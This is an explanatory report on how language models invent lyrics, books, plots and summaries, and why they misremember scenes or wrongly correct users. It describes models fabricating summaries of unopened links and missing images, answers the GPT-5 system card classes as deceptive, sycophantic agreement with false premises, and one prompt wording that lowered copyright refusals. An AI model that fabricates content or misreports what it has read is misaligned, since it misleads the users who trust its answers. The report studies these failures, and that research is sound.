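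How often a model invents an answer also depends on the kind of question. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models about made-up entities, using 15 relations such as which instrument a musician plays. They call a relation linear if a simple mathematical operation can turn the model's internal representation of the subject into that of the answer. They suspect that this operation yields an answer even for an unfamiliar subject. The more linear a relation was, the more often the models invented an answer instead of declining, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. Lu and colleagues call this suggestive rather than direct evidence of the cause. If they are right, a model could decline one question about an unknown musician but invent an answer to another about the same musician.

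### Why a guess scores better than an admission

Developers can train models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that test scores give developers a reason to limit this training. Most of the tests award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a model can score higher by guessing than by abstaining. Three of the paper's four authors were at OpenAI, which competes on the scores they criticise.

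Suppose a test asks for the heroines of 100 obscure songs, and a model has a 20% chance of guessing each name correctly:

always guess: 100 × 0.20 = 20 points on average

always abstain: 100 × 0 = 0 points

The model that guesses also gives about 80 wrong answers, but they don't lower its score. Guessing would still score higher on average than not answering if each guess had a 1% chance of being right. A developer choosing between two otherwise equal models by their scores would pick the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a student who bluffs in an exam because blank answers earn no marks.

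They found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts. They propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the deduction in the question. If a wrong name lost nine points, the guesser in the song test would score −700 on average and should abstain.

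The incentive to guess is real, but its effect on the models is harder to establish. Kalai and colleagues analysed scoring rules but did not train two similar models under different rules to compare how often each invented details. They reproduce a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matches its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. This suggests that later training can make a model's confidence less reliable, but not that test scores were the reason. Most of the ten tests also cover science, mathematics, programming or reasoning, so the argument assumes that a habit of guessing on them carries over to questions about songs and films.

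Another difficulty for the argument is that developers already train models to decline to answer. Google included examples in Gemma 2's training that encourage this, and Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests that similar training can be fairly effective. If scores alone decided how models behave, neither company would have done this training. Kalai and colleagues reply that a few separate tests for hallucination can't outweigh the many popular tests that penalize abstention, which is why they want to change the popular ones. Their argument is then about how strong the pressure to guess is, and some models could still be less affected by it than others.

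A model that can look up a song on the web has less need to guess, and Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces invention. But when a search finds nothing useful, as it may for an obscure album track, the scoring still favours a guess.

The argument is least developed for the questions people ask about creative works. A request to describe a film produces a reply with dozens of claims, and the paper counts the whole reply as an error if any of them is false. Its scoring has no way to reward a model that gives the director, the year and part of the premise, and says that it doesn't know how the film ends. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hedging and leaving out details are also ways to express uncertainty, but their analysis covers only the choice between answering and abstaining.

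## What does a model produce when it is given only a title?

A model given only a title may refuse, produce a mostly accurate text or invent one entirely, depending on the work, the model and the wording of the request. In a 2025 study of song lyrics, three models invented about a quarter of the lines they gave for English hits and most of the lines they gave for Korean ones. Many models will also describe something that doesn't exist if its name sounds plausible. There is much less evidence about what models do when a user means to include a text but it doesn't arrive, though when an image is missing, they often describe it anyway.

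### Lyrics from a title and a singer

In *Beyond English*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for the lyrics of 200 popular songs, 50 each in English, French, Chinese and Korean. The English songs include "Bohemian Rhapsody", "Hotel California" and "Call Me Maybe". Each request gave the title and singer but no lyrics, and told the model to answer in the song's language. The researchers wrote each request in all four languages, which made 800 requests per model, and set the temperature to zero.

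GPT-4o graded the replies. The refusal rate is the share of requests for which the model declined to give lyrics. It combines copyright refusals with abstentions. The hallucination rate covers only the replies that contained lyrics:

hallucination rate = lines not in the real song ÷ lines in the reply

In one example, a model gave six lines of John Lennon's "Imagine". It changed heaven to hell in the first line and made up the second, so the rate was 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. Chen and colleagues reported overall rates for three models:

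| Model | English songs | French songs | Chinese songs | Korean songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22% | 25% | 75% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 23% | 41% | 35% | 86% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 76% | 89% | 79% |

The most likely reason for the differences is how often each song's lyrics appeared in training. Chen and colleagues point out that models train mostly on English text, which makes them more likely to memorise English lyrics. They suspect that copyright safeguards also widen the gap, but they did not test this. They also did not match the songs for fame. "Bohemian Rhapsody" is probably on far more websites than any song on the Korean list, so the table may partly compare worldwide hits with national ones. Models can also differ greatly within one language. For Chinese songs, the rate was 35% for Gemini and 89% for Llama.

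Some of these figures are less reliable than they look. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 190 of its 200 requests for English songs, so its rate of 22% comes from ten replies at most. GPT-4o sometimes counted near misses as inventions, including a slightly garbled half of a real line from the Chinese song "The Moon Represents My Heart". The rate also ignores omissions, so a reply that left out two verses of "Douce France" had a rate of 0%. GPT-4o's grades had a correlation of 0.85 with human grades on a sample of 100, which is high enough to trust a gap between 22% and 97% but not one between 22% and 27%.

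Claude 3.5 Haiku refused nearly every request, except when the researchers asked in Chinese for Korean songs. It then refused only 28% of the time and gave some other reply for 36 of the 50 songs. Chen and colleagues warn that people could exploit this loophole to infringe copyright. But in their measurements, the longest run of tokens that each reply shared with the real song averaged only 2.56. When they asked for the same songs in English, Claude refused every time, and the average was 2.62. Unrelated texts share a token or two by accident, so Claude's replies matched the lyrics no better than its refusals did.

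Chen and colleagues conclude that Claude made up the lyrics. This is the most likely explanation, but they didn't calculate a hallucination rate for Claude, and a Chinese translation of the real lyrics would also have shared few tokens with the Korean. If Claude did make them up, it probably couldn't have recited most of these songs when it refused to. A model's refusal to give lyrics is therefore poor evidence that it remembers them, and a drop in refusals does not mean that it is reproducing real lyrics.

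A few words in the prompt could change whether the model refused or invented an answer. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo in English for Korean songs and told it to answer in Korean, it refused 26% of the time. Without that instruction, it refused every time. The same change made little difference to requests in Chinese, where refusals rose from 20% to 28%.

Developers have since replaced all seven models. A similar request to a current Claude model would largely test the September 2026 rule against reproducing lyrics.

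### Names with nothing behind them

To check whether a model has invented lyrics for a real song, a tester needs the real lyrics. A made-up title makes checking easier, because the model must have invented any specific description of the work. The largest tests of this kind mostly use subjects other than songs, books and films.

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on two sets of invented names. They made the first set by recombining parts of the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. For the second, they used language models to invent businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, and searched the web to check that none existed. They then asked the models for information about each name and counted how often a model replied as if the name were real. The table gives the results for five of the models.

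| Model | Recombined species and medicines | Invented businesses, events and products |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 78% |

All 13 models did worse on the recombined names, possibly because these names contain real parts that a model has seen before. If so, a decoy title assembled from real titles might fool a model more often than a completely new one. But the two sets also cover different subjects, so the comparison cannot show that the way the names were constructed caused the difference.

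A model can also get a low score by declining too often. Llama 3.1 405B did best on invented names, but it declined 57% of the questions in another part of the test, where the answers were in Wikipedia. GPT-4o declined 4% of those questions and answered 53% correctly, compared with 32% for Llama.

*PhantomBench*, which has more than 60,000 invented names, also varied the question. Six widely used open-weight models treated an invented name as real 16% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33% when asked what it meant. The effect was much larger for GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, at its low reasoning setting. On a set of invented events, places and works, it wrongly accepted 5% when asked whether they existed, but invented a meaning for 62% and a location for 80%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate varied less, at 29% for both existence and meaning and 36% for location.

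People usually ask what a song's second verse is about without first asking whether the song exists. The question presumes that the song exists and has a second verse. The results suggest that models invent more details in response to this kind of question, but fewer than 2% of the invented entities in *PhantomBench* came from the names of creative works and places. Most were events such as conferences and elections. Titles like "Rock The Great Crime", one of the test's examples, may also be odd enough to make a model less likely to invent details.

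The same researchers read 64 replies in which models abstained, and found that 11 of them still contained false information about something related. For example, a model might say it doesn't know a song, then wrongly describe the album it supposedly comes from. They also noticed that web search often helped chatbots abstain, probably because it found no matches, though they did not measure this.

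Titles released after a model's training cutoff are harder to study because the work is real, and the training data may cover its author and include news from before its release. Bang and colleagues distinguish outdated answers from invented ones. If a model trained up to September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo, it is out of date but consistent with its training data. The same is true if it names a novelist's previous book as the latest one, but if it supplies a plot for the new book, it is inventing. Ferrando and colleagues' test with new songs measured only internal activity, so it doesn't show how often models invent such details.

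### The summer reading list of May 2025

Two American newspapers published a "Summer reading list for 2025" in which ten of the 15 books did not exist, though all the authors were real. According to PEN America, a writers' organisation, the list appeared in the *Chicago Sun-Times* on 18 May and in *The Philadelphia Inquirer* a few days earlier. The Present Age's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published an AI-Generated Summer Reading List* lists the ten authors credited with invented novels, including Isabel Allende, Andy Weir, Min Jin Lee and Percival Everett.

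404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* reports that the person who produced the list admitted using AI for part of it and was "completely embarrassed" to have missed the errors. The *Sun-Times* had licensed the whole section from King Features, which is owned by the magazine publisher Hearst. A spokesman for the newspaper's owner said that nobody there had reviewed it (Willison, 2025).

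This differs from a title-only prompt because the AI apparently supplied the titles as well as the descriptions. The case shows that an invented book can look real enough to reach print when nobody checks whether it exists. We can't tell from it how often such lists contain invented books, since it is a single case that reached the news because it went wrong.

Literary Hub's *Here are some real book recommendations based on those fake books* lists the five real books as *Bonjour Tristesse*, *Dandelion Wine*, *Atonement*, *Call Me by Your Name* and *Beautiful Ruins*. The newest came out in 2012, so people had been writing about all five for over a decade. A model asked for books for the summer of 2025 may have been trained on plenty of text about the other ten authors but none about their latest books. If so, the invented novels resemble the answers models give about titles published after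 their training cutoff. Checking this would require the original prompt and the name of the model.

### When the text never arrives

Sometimes a user thinks the model has the text when it doesn't. The user may have pasted a link the model can't open, attached an empty file, or typed "here is my story" and forgotten to paste it.

The best-known examples involve links. In March 2023, Willison found that ChatGPT appeared to summarise web pages it couldn't open. One was an article in *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, whose address contained the words "angry fans demand Nickelback refunds". A model can write a plausible summary from those words alone. Willison had used ChatGPT since its launch and still nearly believed it was reading the pages. When he gave it a link to a Google Doc, it replied that it couldn't open the document, but wrongly suggested that a public link would help.

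Later versions of ChatGPT could open web pages, but some sites blocked them. *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article* (Willison, 2024) reports that Patel, the editor of the technology site The Verge, asked GPT-4o to summarise an article he had written. The Verge blocked ChatGPT, and the model invented the entire summary. A year later, Guinzburg (2025), in *Diabolus Ex Machina*, published screenshots of a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It discussed the essays she had linked to and quoted lines she hadn't written. Patel and Guinzburg could recognise the inventions because they had written the pieces themselves, but someone asking about another person's essay might not notice.

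Attachments can fail without an error message. A PDF made from scanned or photographed pages may contain only pictures of the words, in which case text-extraction software returns nothing. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a Japanese university hospital that handles this by giving the model images of the pages. The hospital's system also inserts either the full text of a document or none of it, so that the model won't read part of a document and answer as if it had read it all. Without such precautions, a scanned film script could reach a model as an empty file with a descriptive name.

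Researchers have tested missing images more thoroughly than missing text. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from image-based questions in 20 subject areas and counted how often models described the missing images without expressing any doubt. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions of the kind that testers commonly use, most models did it 90% to 100% of the time.

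Training can reduce the problem, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's safety tests from August 2025. During training, the company removed important content from some requests, disabled tools in others, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. It then compared the model with its predecessor, o3, by counting how often each gave a deceptive reply, such as an answer about an image that wasn't there:

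| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (thinking version) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about charts, with the images removed | 87% | 9% |
| Web browsing tasks with broken tools | 61% | 11% |

The 9% is hard to reconcile with the results from *Mirage*, which also tested GPT-5. The *Mirage* figure is an average over several models and many kinds of image, while OpenAI used one set of questions about charts and its own definition of deception. OpenAI had also trained the model on tasks with missing content, so its test may have resembled the training more closely than an ordinary user's request would.

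Asadi and colleagues also found that models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six widely used tests without the images, because the wording of a question often gave away the answer. GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told there was no image and asked to guess than when the question implied that an image was present. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model received the image. A correct answer about a story may also be weak evidence that the model received the text, especially if the user's questions mention the characters and what happens to them.

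For text, the closest test is *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small study that gave two models reference material covering only part of each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the material did not cover (140 of 196), and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90% (161 of 178). Adding one sentence that told the models to stay within the material reduced these figures to 0% and 6%. But the questions were about practical subjects such as entry requirements and family rights, and the models always had some text to work from.

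Few tests leave out the whole text, and none of these studies asked a model about a story or song that the user had forgotten to paste. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) has a suitable scoring method, in which a grader records whether a model's summary of each document is present, missing or replaced by an admission that the model couldn't produce it. A test for creative works could use the same categories with an empty attachment, a dead link and an empty paste. The empty paste should be the easiest for a model to notice, since there is no file name or web address from which to guess the contents, but this hasn't been tested.

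### How the inventions are put together

When a model invents a work, it tends to build on whatever the prompt contains. One song on Chen and colleagues' Korean list is titled, roughly, "The Silence of My Beloved". A model that couldn't recall the words wrote that the beloved is quiet and the singer is lonely, and repeated this eight times. None of it was in the real song, but it would seem reasonable to anyone who knew only the title. ChatGPT could similarly invent an article from the headline in a web address.

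The invented novels of 2025 came with similar descriptions. The list called Allende's *Tidewater Dreams* her "first climate fiction novel", as WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* reports, and set Everett's *The Rainmakers* in a future American West where artificial rain is a luxury. Book and Film Globe's *These Aren’t the Books You’re Looking For* cites Brit Bennett's *Hurricane Season*, about family tensions as a storm approaches, and Rebecca Makkai's *Boiling Point*, about a climate activist. Each plot suits its title and would suit a literary novel, but they look less convincing together because at least four of the ten are about climate or extreme weather.

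Inventions can also include real names, as in GPT-4.1's imitation of *A Game of Thrones*. Fernanda Melchor wrote a real novel called *Hurricane Season*, so a search for the title alone would have seemed to confirm that Bennett's book existed. Only a search for the title and author together would have exposed the error. In *HalluLens*, Claude described the non-existent plant *Koponeniella brandegeei* as a flowering species from Mexico and took its genus, *Koponeniella*, from the name.

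Precise details don't make a description more trustworthy. In *Mirage*, models gave car licence plates and expiry dates for images they had never received. They could also favour dramatic answers over ordinary ones. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose patients from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each, it named a disease more often than it called the result normal or gave no diagnosis. Invented plots may also lean towards dramatic events, but the evidence on what these plots borrow and how they are built consists of individual examples rather than counts.

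## Why does a model misremember scenes from well-known shows and films?

A model may misremember a scene because another version is easier to produce, either because people retell it more often or because it suits a character's reputation. In a blog study from July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model since replaced, made this kind of error about a scene in *Seinfeld* and "corrected" a user who had described it accurately. The model often got that scene wrong but rarely made errors about other facts. The study didn't measure how often each version appeared in the training data, but experiments on other models support parts of the explanation.

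### The polygraph in "The Beard"

In this 1995 episode, Jerry is dating a police officer, Cathy Tierney, and tells her he doesn't watch the soap opera *Melrose Place*. She doesn't believe him and arranges a polygraph test, where he cracks under questions about the plot. His friend George refuses to coach him and says only, "It's not a lie if you believe it."

In *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, the blogger shubhamg describes asking Opus 4.8 about the episode in the Claude app. The message was full of typing mistakes and called the soap "Melrose palace", but it correctly said that Jerry was hiding his taste for it. The model replied that the character was George, that he was dating a police officer named Gwen, and that Jerry coached him with the line about lying. These errors are consistent with each other, because if George takes the test, somebody else has to give the advice. Gwen is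 a real *Seinfeld* character, but she is Jerry's girlfriend in an episode three seasons later. The model also swapped George and Jerry at maximum thinking effort, and it agreed when the user said that George took the test.

To measure how often a model makes an error, which a few chats can't show, shubhamg sent each question many times through Anthropic's programming interface, with web search off and a chosen system prompt and thinking effort. The author preregistered the study, fixing the questions, predictions and grading rules before collecting data. It grew to about 2,250 requests to several Claude models and cost about $50.

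Most of the questions were about facts with a lure. George is the lure in "The Beard" because he is the show's habitual liar. The script reinforces this when Jerry thinks he can beat the lie detector. Elaine compares him to George, and Jerry calls George one of the most deceitful minds of the age.

### Three ways to ask about the same fact

The study asked about each fact in three framings:

| Framing | Example | What it tests |
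|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | Which character takes the polygraph in "The Beard"? | Whether the model recalls the fact when the user suggests no answer |
| True premise | The user says it was Jerry | Whether the model contradicts a user who is right |
| False premise | The user says it was George | Whether the model agrees with a user who is wrong |

Testing a model with only one framing of a question can be misleading. If a model confirms that Jerry took the test, it may remember the scene or may just be agreeing with the user. Another Claude model, for instance, usually confirmed Jerry when the user named him but never named him when asked the neutral question. If a model answers the neutral question correctly but rejects the true premise, the fact is in its weights and something in the user's message led it to a different answer.

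Agreeing with a false premise is also weak evidence that a model doesn't know the truth. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings, then argued for a false answer for up to four turns. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, gave in on 300 of 313 questions. The researchers then retested the same model on 46 cases from a separate run in which it had given in. With the whole argument still in the conversation, it answered 16 correctly. When they replaced the argument with the original question and a neutral reply, it answered 42 correctly. The same comparison showed no clear difference in the Qwen and DeepSeek models they tested.

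### How often Opus 4.8 put George in the chair

The table gives the error rates for the polygraph question:

| What the model received | System prompt | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| A clean, neutral question | Varied | 1 of 180 (under 1%) |
| The original misspelt message | None | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| The original misspelt message | The Claude app's | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| The same message with the typing tidied | The Claude app's | 5 of 30 (17%) |

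In the second row, the model was wrong in 19 of the 30 replies, was right in eight and declined to answer in three. Thinking effort made no visible difference, with ten of 15 replies wrong at low effort and nine of 15 at high effort.

The denominator in the first row is uncertain because parts of the post give 140, while the runs listed in its appendix appear to add up to 220. With only one error, the rate is below 1% either way. On a test made up of direct questions, the model would therefore have seemed to know this fact almost perfectly.

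The rise from under 1% to 63% can't be attributed to typing errors alone, because the two prompts differ in other ways. The clean question asks for one name and mentions the polygraph. The original message contains a true premise, asks for confirmation of a half-remembered plot, and mentions neither the polygraph nor the episode's title. The last two rows are the fairest test of typing, because they share a premise and a system prompt. If tidying made no difference, a gap as large as 14 against 5 would arise by chance about one time in 40. There is no result for Opus 4.8 with the tidied message and no system prompt.

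The evidence about the system prompt is weaker. shubhamg concludes that the prompt protected against the error, but a gap as large as 19 to 14 would turn up roughly 30% of the time even if the prompt had no effect.

Another chat suggests that the type of question matters as well as its spelling. A user in the app asked Opus 4.8 to describe the *Melrose Place* plot in *Seinfeld*, without making any claim about it, and the model again described George as the one lying. The request had no typing errors, but it required the model to reconstruct the whole scene. This is a single screenshot, so it can't show how often the error occurs.

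Results from other studies differ on how much wording matters. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) used a language model to turn written test questions into casual speech, then gave both versions to five models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Accuracy was clearly lower on the casual version in 21 of 30 combinations of model and test, and clearly higher in one. Adding only filler words to the written questions also lowered accuracy for most models. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), typing errors lowered three models' accuracy by different amounts on a small set of legal questions.

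By contrast, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It compared questions that closely followed the source text with more natural wordings, and found no significant effect in 104 statistical tests. The natural questions were still complete and correctly spelt, and contained no claim for the model to dispute. The study also compared results across many facts, which could hide a large effect on a few fragile ones.

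### Most facts held up

shubhamg tested three models on eight facts to find out whether the polygraph error was unusual. Opus 4.8 wrongly corrected a true premise in 6 of 40 replies and accepted a false one in 5 of 40. All three models' errors were on the same three sitcom questions.

Models then answered fifteen new questions about sitcoms, dramas, films and books. There was one clear failure, in which a model accepted a false premise. No model could be convinced that a famous character's death didn't happen. A later reading of the replies found subtler problems on three of the questions, where models had rejected something true.

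The study included some questions about real people because of a 2023 case in which ChatGPT described Brian Hood, who exposed a bribery scandal in Australia, as one of the people convicted in it. Five questions were designed to tempt models into similarly confusing the accuser with the accused, but no model did.

The last experiment compared tidy and messy phrasing on several facts, always with a true premise. The messy versions also contained a small deliberate mistake to check whether the model used the details of the message.

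| Fact | Wrong with tidy phrasing | Wrong with messy phrasing | Noticed the deliberate mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes the polygraph | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Each of five well-established facts | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | About 8 of 8 |

From this, shubhamg concludes that messy phrasing worsens an existing weakness but does little when the model remembers a fact well. The results fit this conclusion, but only one fact shows a weakness getting worse. With eight replies per version, a gap as large as 1 against 5 would arise by chance about one time in eight. The five facts the model remembered well are more informative, because they show that messy phrasing doesn't always cause errors.

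The study also has limits that more repeats wouldn't fix. One person chose the questions, and everything after the initial pilot departed from the preregistered plan. All the systematic data come from one company's models. A simpler grading rule based on names proved unreliable, so Claude models, mainly Fable 5, read and graded most of the replies, with spot-checks by the author. A second check of 90 verdicts found no disagreements, but a grader related to the model under test might make the same mistakes about a scene. This is less of a concern for the polygraph scene, because the author had checked the script, than for scenes that few people have written about.

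### Six kinds of error

After reading about 900 replies in full, shubhamg sorted the errors into six kinds. Two of the examples come from Claude models other than Opus 4.8.

| Kind of error | Example | How often |
|---|---|---|
| The likeliest character replaces the right one | Opus 4.8 says that George, not Jerry, took the polygraph | 19 of 30 with the misspelt message |
| The model accepts the user's mistake | The user says that George took the polygraph, and Opus 4.7 agrees | 5 of 5 |
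| A famous version replaces the precise one | In *Arrested Development*, George Michael burns down a banana stand with his father Michael's blessing. The model insists that Michael acted alone | 11 of 16 |
| The model denies that something happened | Fable 5 says it knows of no such episode of *Frasier*, though the episode is real | 2 or 3 of 5 |
| The model calls a true statement unverifiable | The model rejects a true statement about a story, but gives the same fact when correcting a false one | Found on two questions |
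| The model doubts a documented event | The model states a finding about the *Empress of Ireland* shipwreck when asked, but disputes it when the user states it | 5 of 5 |

The banana stand error was equally common with tidy and messy phrasing. In a well-known line, Michael claims to have burned the stand down himself, and anyone who knew only that line would make the same mistake.

According to shubhamg, every false correction was about fiction and every false doubt was about real people. The table doesn't support such a clean division, because the statements the model called unverifiable were about fiction. The categories are still useful for checking answers about a film. Someone searching for wrong names would catch the reply that puts George in the polygraph chair, but would miss one that denies a real episode exists.

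### Rejecting a user who is right

Models can reject true statements, and trying to stop them from agreeing with false ones can make this worse. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, studied methods for catching false assumptions in questions, many of which extract each assumption and ask a model whether it is true. Without reference material, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 277 of 300 false assumptions built from Wikidata, but it also rejected 78 of 300 true ones. On questions about cancer, it rejected 78 of 116 true assumptions, and turning on its reasoning raised this to 91.

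Wang and colleagues found that the methods that caught the most false assumptions in questions generally did worst on questions whose assumptions were true. Asking the question without telling the model to check it led to the fewest wrongful corrections. They also labelled 100 real questions that people had asked chatbots and found that only about 13 contained a false assumption, so a model that is too ready to correct people will often correct someone who is right.

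Training can have a similar effect. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested 1,000 cases in which a model had answered wrongly and a simulated user then tentatively suggested the right answer. Older open-weight models fine-tuned on examples of resisting sycophancy accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections.

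This makes it plausible that similar training contributed to Opus 4.8's errors, as shubhamg suspects. But the study didn't examine Anthropic's training, and sycophancy training can't explain why the model chose George. It also can't fully explain the error in the app, where the model told the same false story even though the user had made no claim.

The shipwreck example also raises the possibility that models treat a fact as less credible when a user states it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models challenged false statements less often when the prompt attributed them to a textbook than to a friend. A stated source can therefore change how a model responds. However, that experiment was about false statements, and the shipwreck finding is true.

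### Can a more familiar version displace the true one?

To explain why models put George in the chair, shubhamg proposes that they favour the "most fluent" version of a memory. A version might be fluent because many people have retold it or because it fits the character. The study can't separate these causes because nobody counted how many training texts put George in the chair and how many put Jerry there.

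*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* tests the first cause with known frequencies. In it, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on artificial data in which some patterns were more common than others. They illustrate the idea with greetings. If a model often sees "Happy New Year" and rarely sees "Happy Groundhog Day", it may continue "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". The part that the phrases share has then outweighed the word that distinguishes them. To measure this, the researchers compared how often the model gave the common answer to each kind of prompt:

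relative error rate = common answer to rare prompts ÷ common answer to common prompts

The rate rose with the logarithm of the popularity ratio:

relative error rate = α × log(P ÷ P₀)

Here, P is the number of common examples divided by the number of rare ones, and α and P₀ are constants fitted to the results. Multiplying P by a given factor always adds the same amount to the error rate, so going from 2:1 to 10:1 adds as much as going from 10:1 to 50:1. Errors also rose when the distinguishing words made up a smaller part of the prompt, and when the model was larger.

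The polygraph error fits this pattern. The true scene and the false one both involve a sitcom, a lie and a lie detector, and only the name "Jerry" distinguishes them. If text about lying in *Seinfeld* usually involves George, the shared details in the user's message could outweigh the name. But artificial data contain none of the reviews, scripts and jokes from which a model learns about a sitcom, so the formula can't predict how often a model will misremember a particular scene.

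Zhang and colleagues also tested OLMo, a model whose training data are public. When they asked it for outstanding Black scientists, it named people who were white or Asian. They counted 120,650 mentions for the non-Black side of the comparison and 15,204 for the Black side. When they asked for female AI scientists, it included two men. The count for that comparison was 431 to 0, so the model may have had no correct version to displace. They show only a handful of such questions and give no error rates.

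A model may still have the true version of a scene stored even when a false one displaces it. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the text that originally came before it. By this measure, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. Without thinking, it could answer every version of the question for only 63.3% of the stored obscure facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Opus 4.8 likewise recalled Jerry when a clean question supplied the right cues, but not when the message lacked them.

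In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, thinking let reasoning models recall 40% to 65% of the stored facts they couldn't otherwise recall, but in the other study it didn't help Opus 4.8 with the polygraph. Extra thinking may help more when a model can't produce an answer than when it produces a coherent false one, though neither study tested this.

Some results count against the explanation, or at least show that it is incomplete. Models had no trouble with most of the facts that had lures, so a tempting wrong answer isn't enough to cause an error. Another Claude model gave the *Melrose Place* plot to Elaine or Kramer, neither of whom is the show's designated liar. The preregistered prediction was that models would do worse on facts with a lure than on eight control facts where the truth and the stereotype agree, but this comparison was never made, so the study doesn't show that lures increase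 errors. Fluency wasn't measured in advance either, which makes it too easy to call a version fluent just because the model chose it.

### Misplaced quotations and swapped characters

Across the study's runs, models reassigned George's line even more freely than the polygraph test, giving it to Jerry, Kramer, Elaine and, once, Jerry's mother. Sometimes a reply got the main event right, with Jerry taking the test, but still gave the line to the wrong character.

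Models also struggle to attribute quotations from real people. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models who wrote isolated quotations. On a set of 7,964 quotations from 2,968 authors, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were right only about 25% to 27% of the time. Accuracy rose with an author's fame, measured by the number of Google results for the name. This fits the idea that models recall frequent associations better, but it doesn't show that they give obscure authors' words to famous ones. The closest evidence for that kind of error is still *Speak, Memory*, where wrong character names tended to come from memorised books.

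Character errors don't always come from memory, because models also make them with the scene in front of them. *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (2026) gave three open-source models video from *Friends*, *Castle* and *The Big Bang Theory* and asked 124 questions per show about what a named character wore. The researchers then replaced the name in each question with that of another main character, leaving the video and answer options unchanged. Characters usually wear different clothes, so most answers should have changed. On *Friends* and *Castle*, only 4% to 17% did, and on *The Big Bang Theory* no model changed more than 31%, so their answers mostly didn't depend on which character the question named.

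## Does putting the text in the prompt stop a model from relying on memory?

No, a model can still draw on what it learned in training, though supplying the text usually makes its answers more complete and accurate. With a famous work, a correct answer rarely shows whether the model used the prompt or its memory. In a 2026 study of 25 classics, summaries from the full text were usually more complete than summaries from memory, but for a few books the summaries from memory were often more complete. In tests on novels they could not have memorised, models also made errors when given the text, including invented quotations.

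### Twenty-five classics, read and remembered

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for very detailed plot summaries of 25 well-known works. These ranged in length from *A Doll's House*, with fewer than 30,000 words, to *The Count of Monte Cristo*, with almost half a million. Both models have context windows of a million tokens, so even the longest book fitted.

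One prompt gave only the title and author, and told the model to summarise the original book and not a film or television version. The other contained the full text without naming the book, and told the model not to use anything it already knew about it. Each model wrote five summaries of each book from memory and five from the text. The researchers paired every memory summary with every full-text summary, which made 25 pairs per book, and asked a model to judge which of the two was more complete:

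book score = pairs won by memory − pairs won by the full text

The score is the number of pairs won by the summary written from memory minus the number won by the summary written from the full text, so it ranges from −25 to 25. Each model judged its own summaries and the other model's, and the researchers ran everything at two temperatures.

The average score across the 25 books was negative for every combination of writer, judge and temperature, meaning that summaries written from the full text did better overall. Many individual books scored below −20. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 0.9 made little difference. As a judge, GPT-4.1 favoured the memory summaries more than Gemini did, whichever model had written them.

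Four works stood out. For *Ulysses*, summaries written from memory won in most configurations, but the scores varied a lot with temperature. *The Count of Monte Cristo* scored above 20 for some pairs of writer and judge. *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy* scored between 19 and 25 when Gemini wrote the summaries, but between −3 and −25 when GPT-4.1 did.

Fu and colleagues suggest that very long, poetic or structurally complex works are hard to summarise from the text. They think the model lost track of material in the middle of the very long prompt for *The Count of Monte Cristo*. Prompt length can't explain the result for *Hamlet*, which is one of the shorter works on the list. Verse or drama alone can't explain the results for *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy* either, because GPT-4.1 did better with the same texts than without them.

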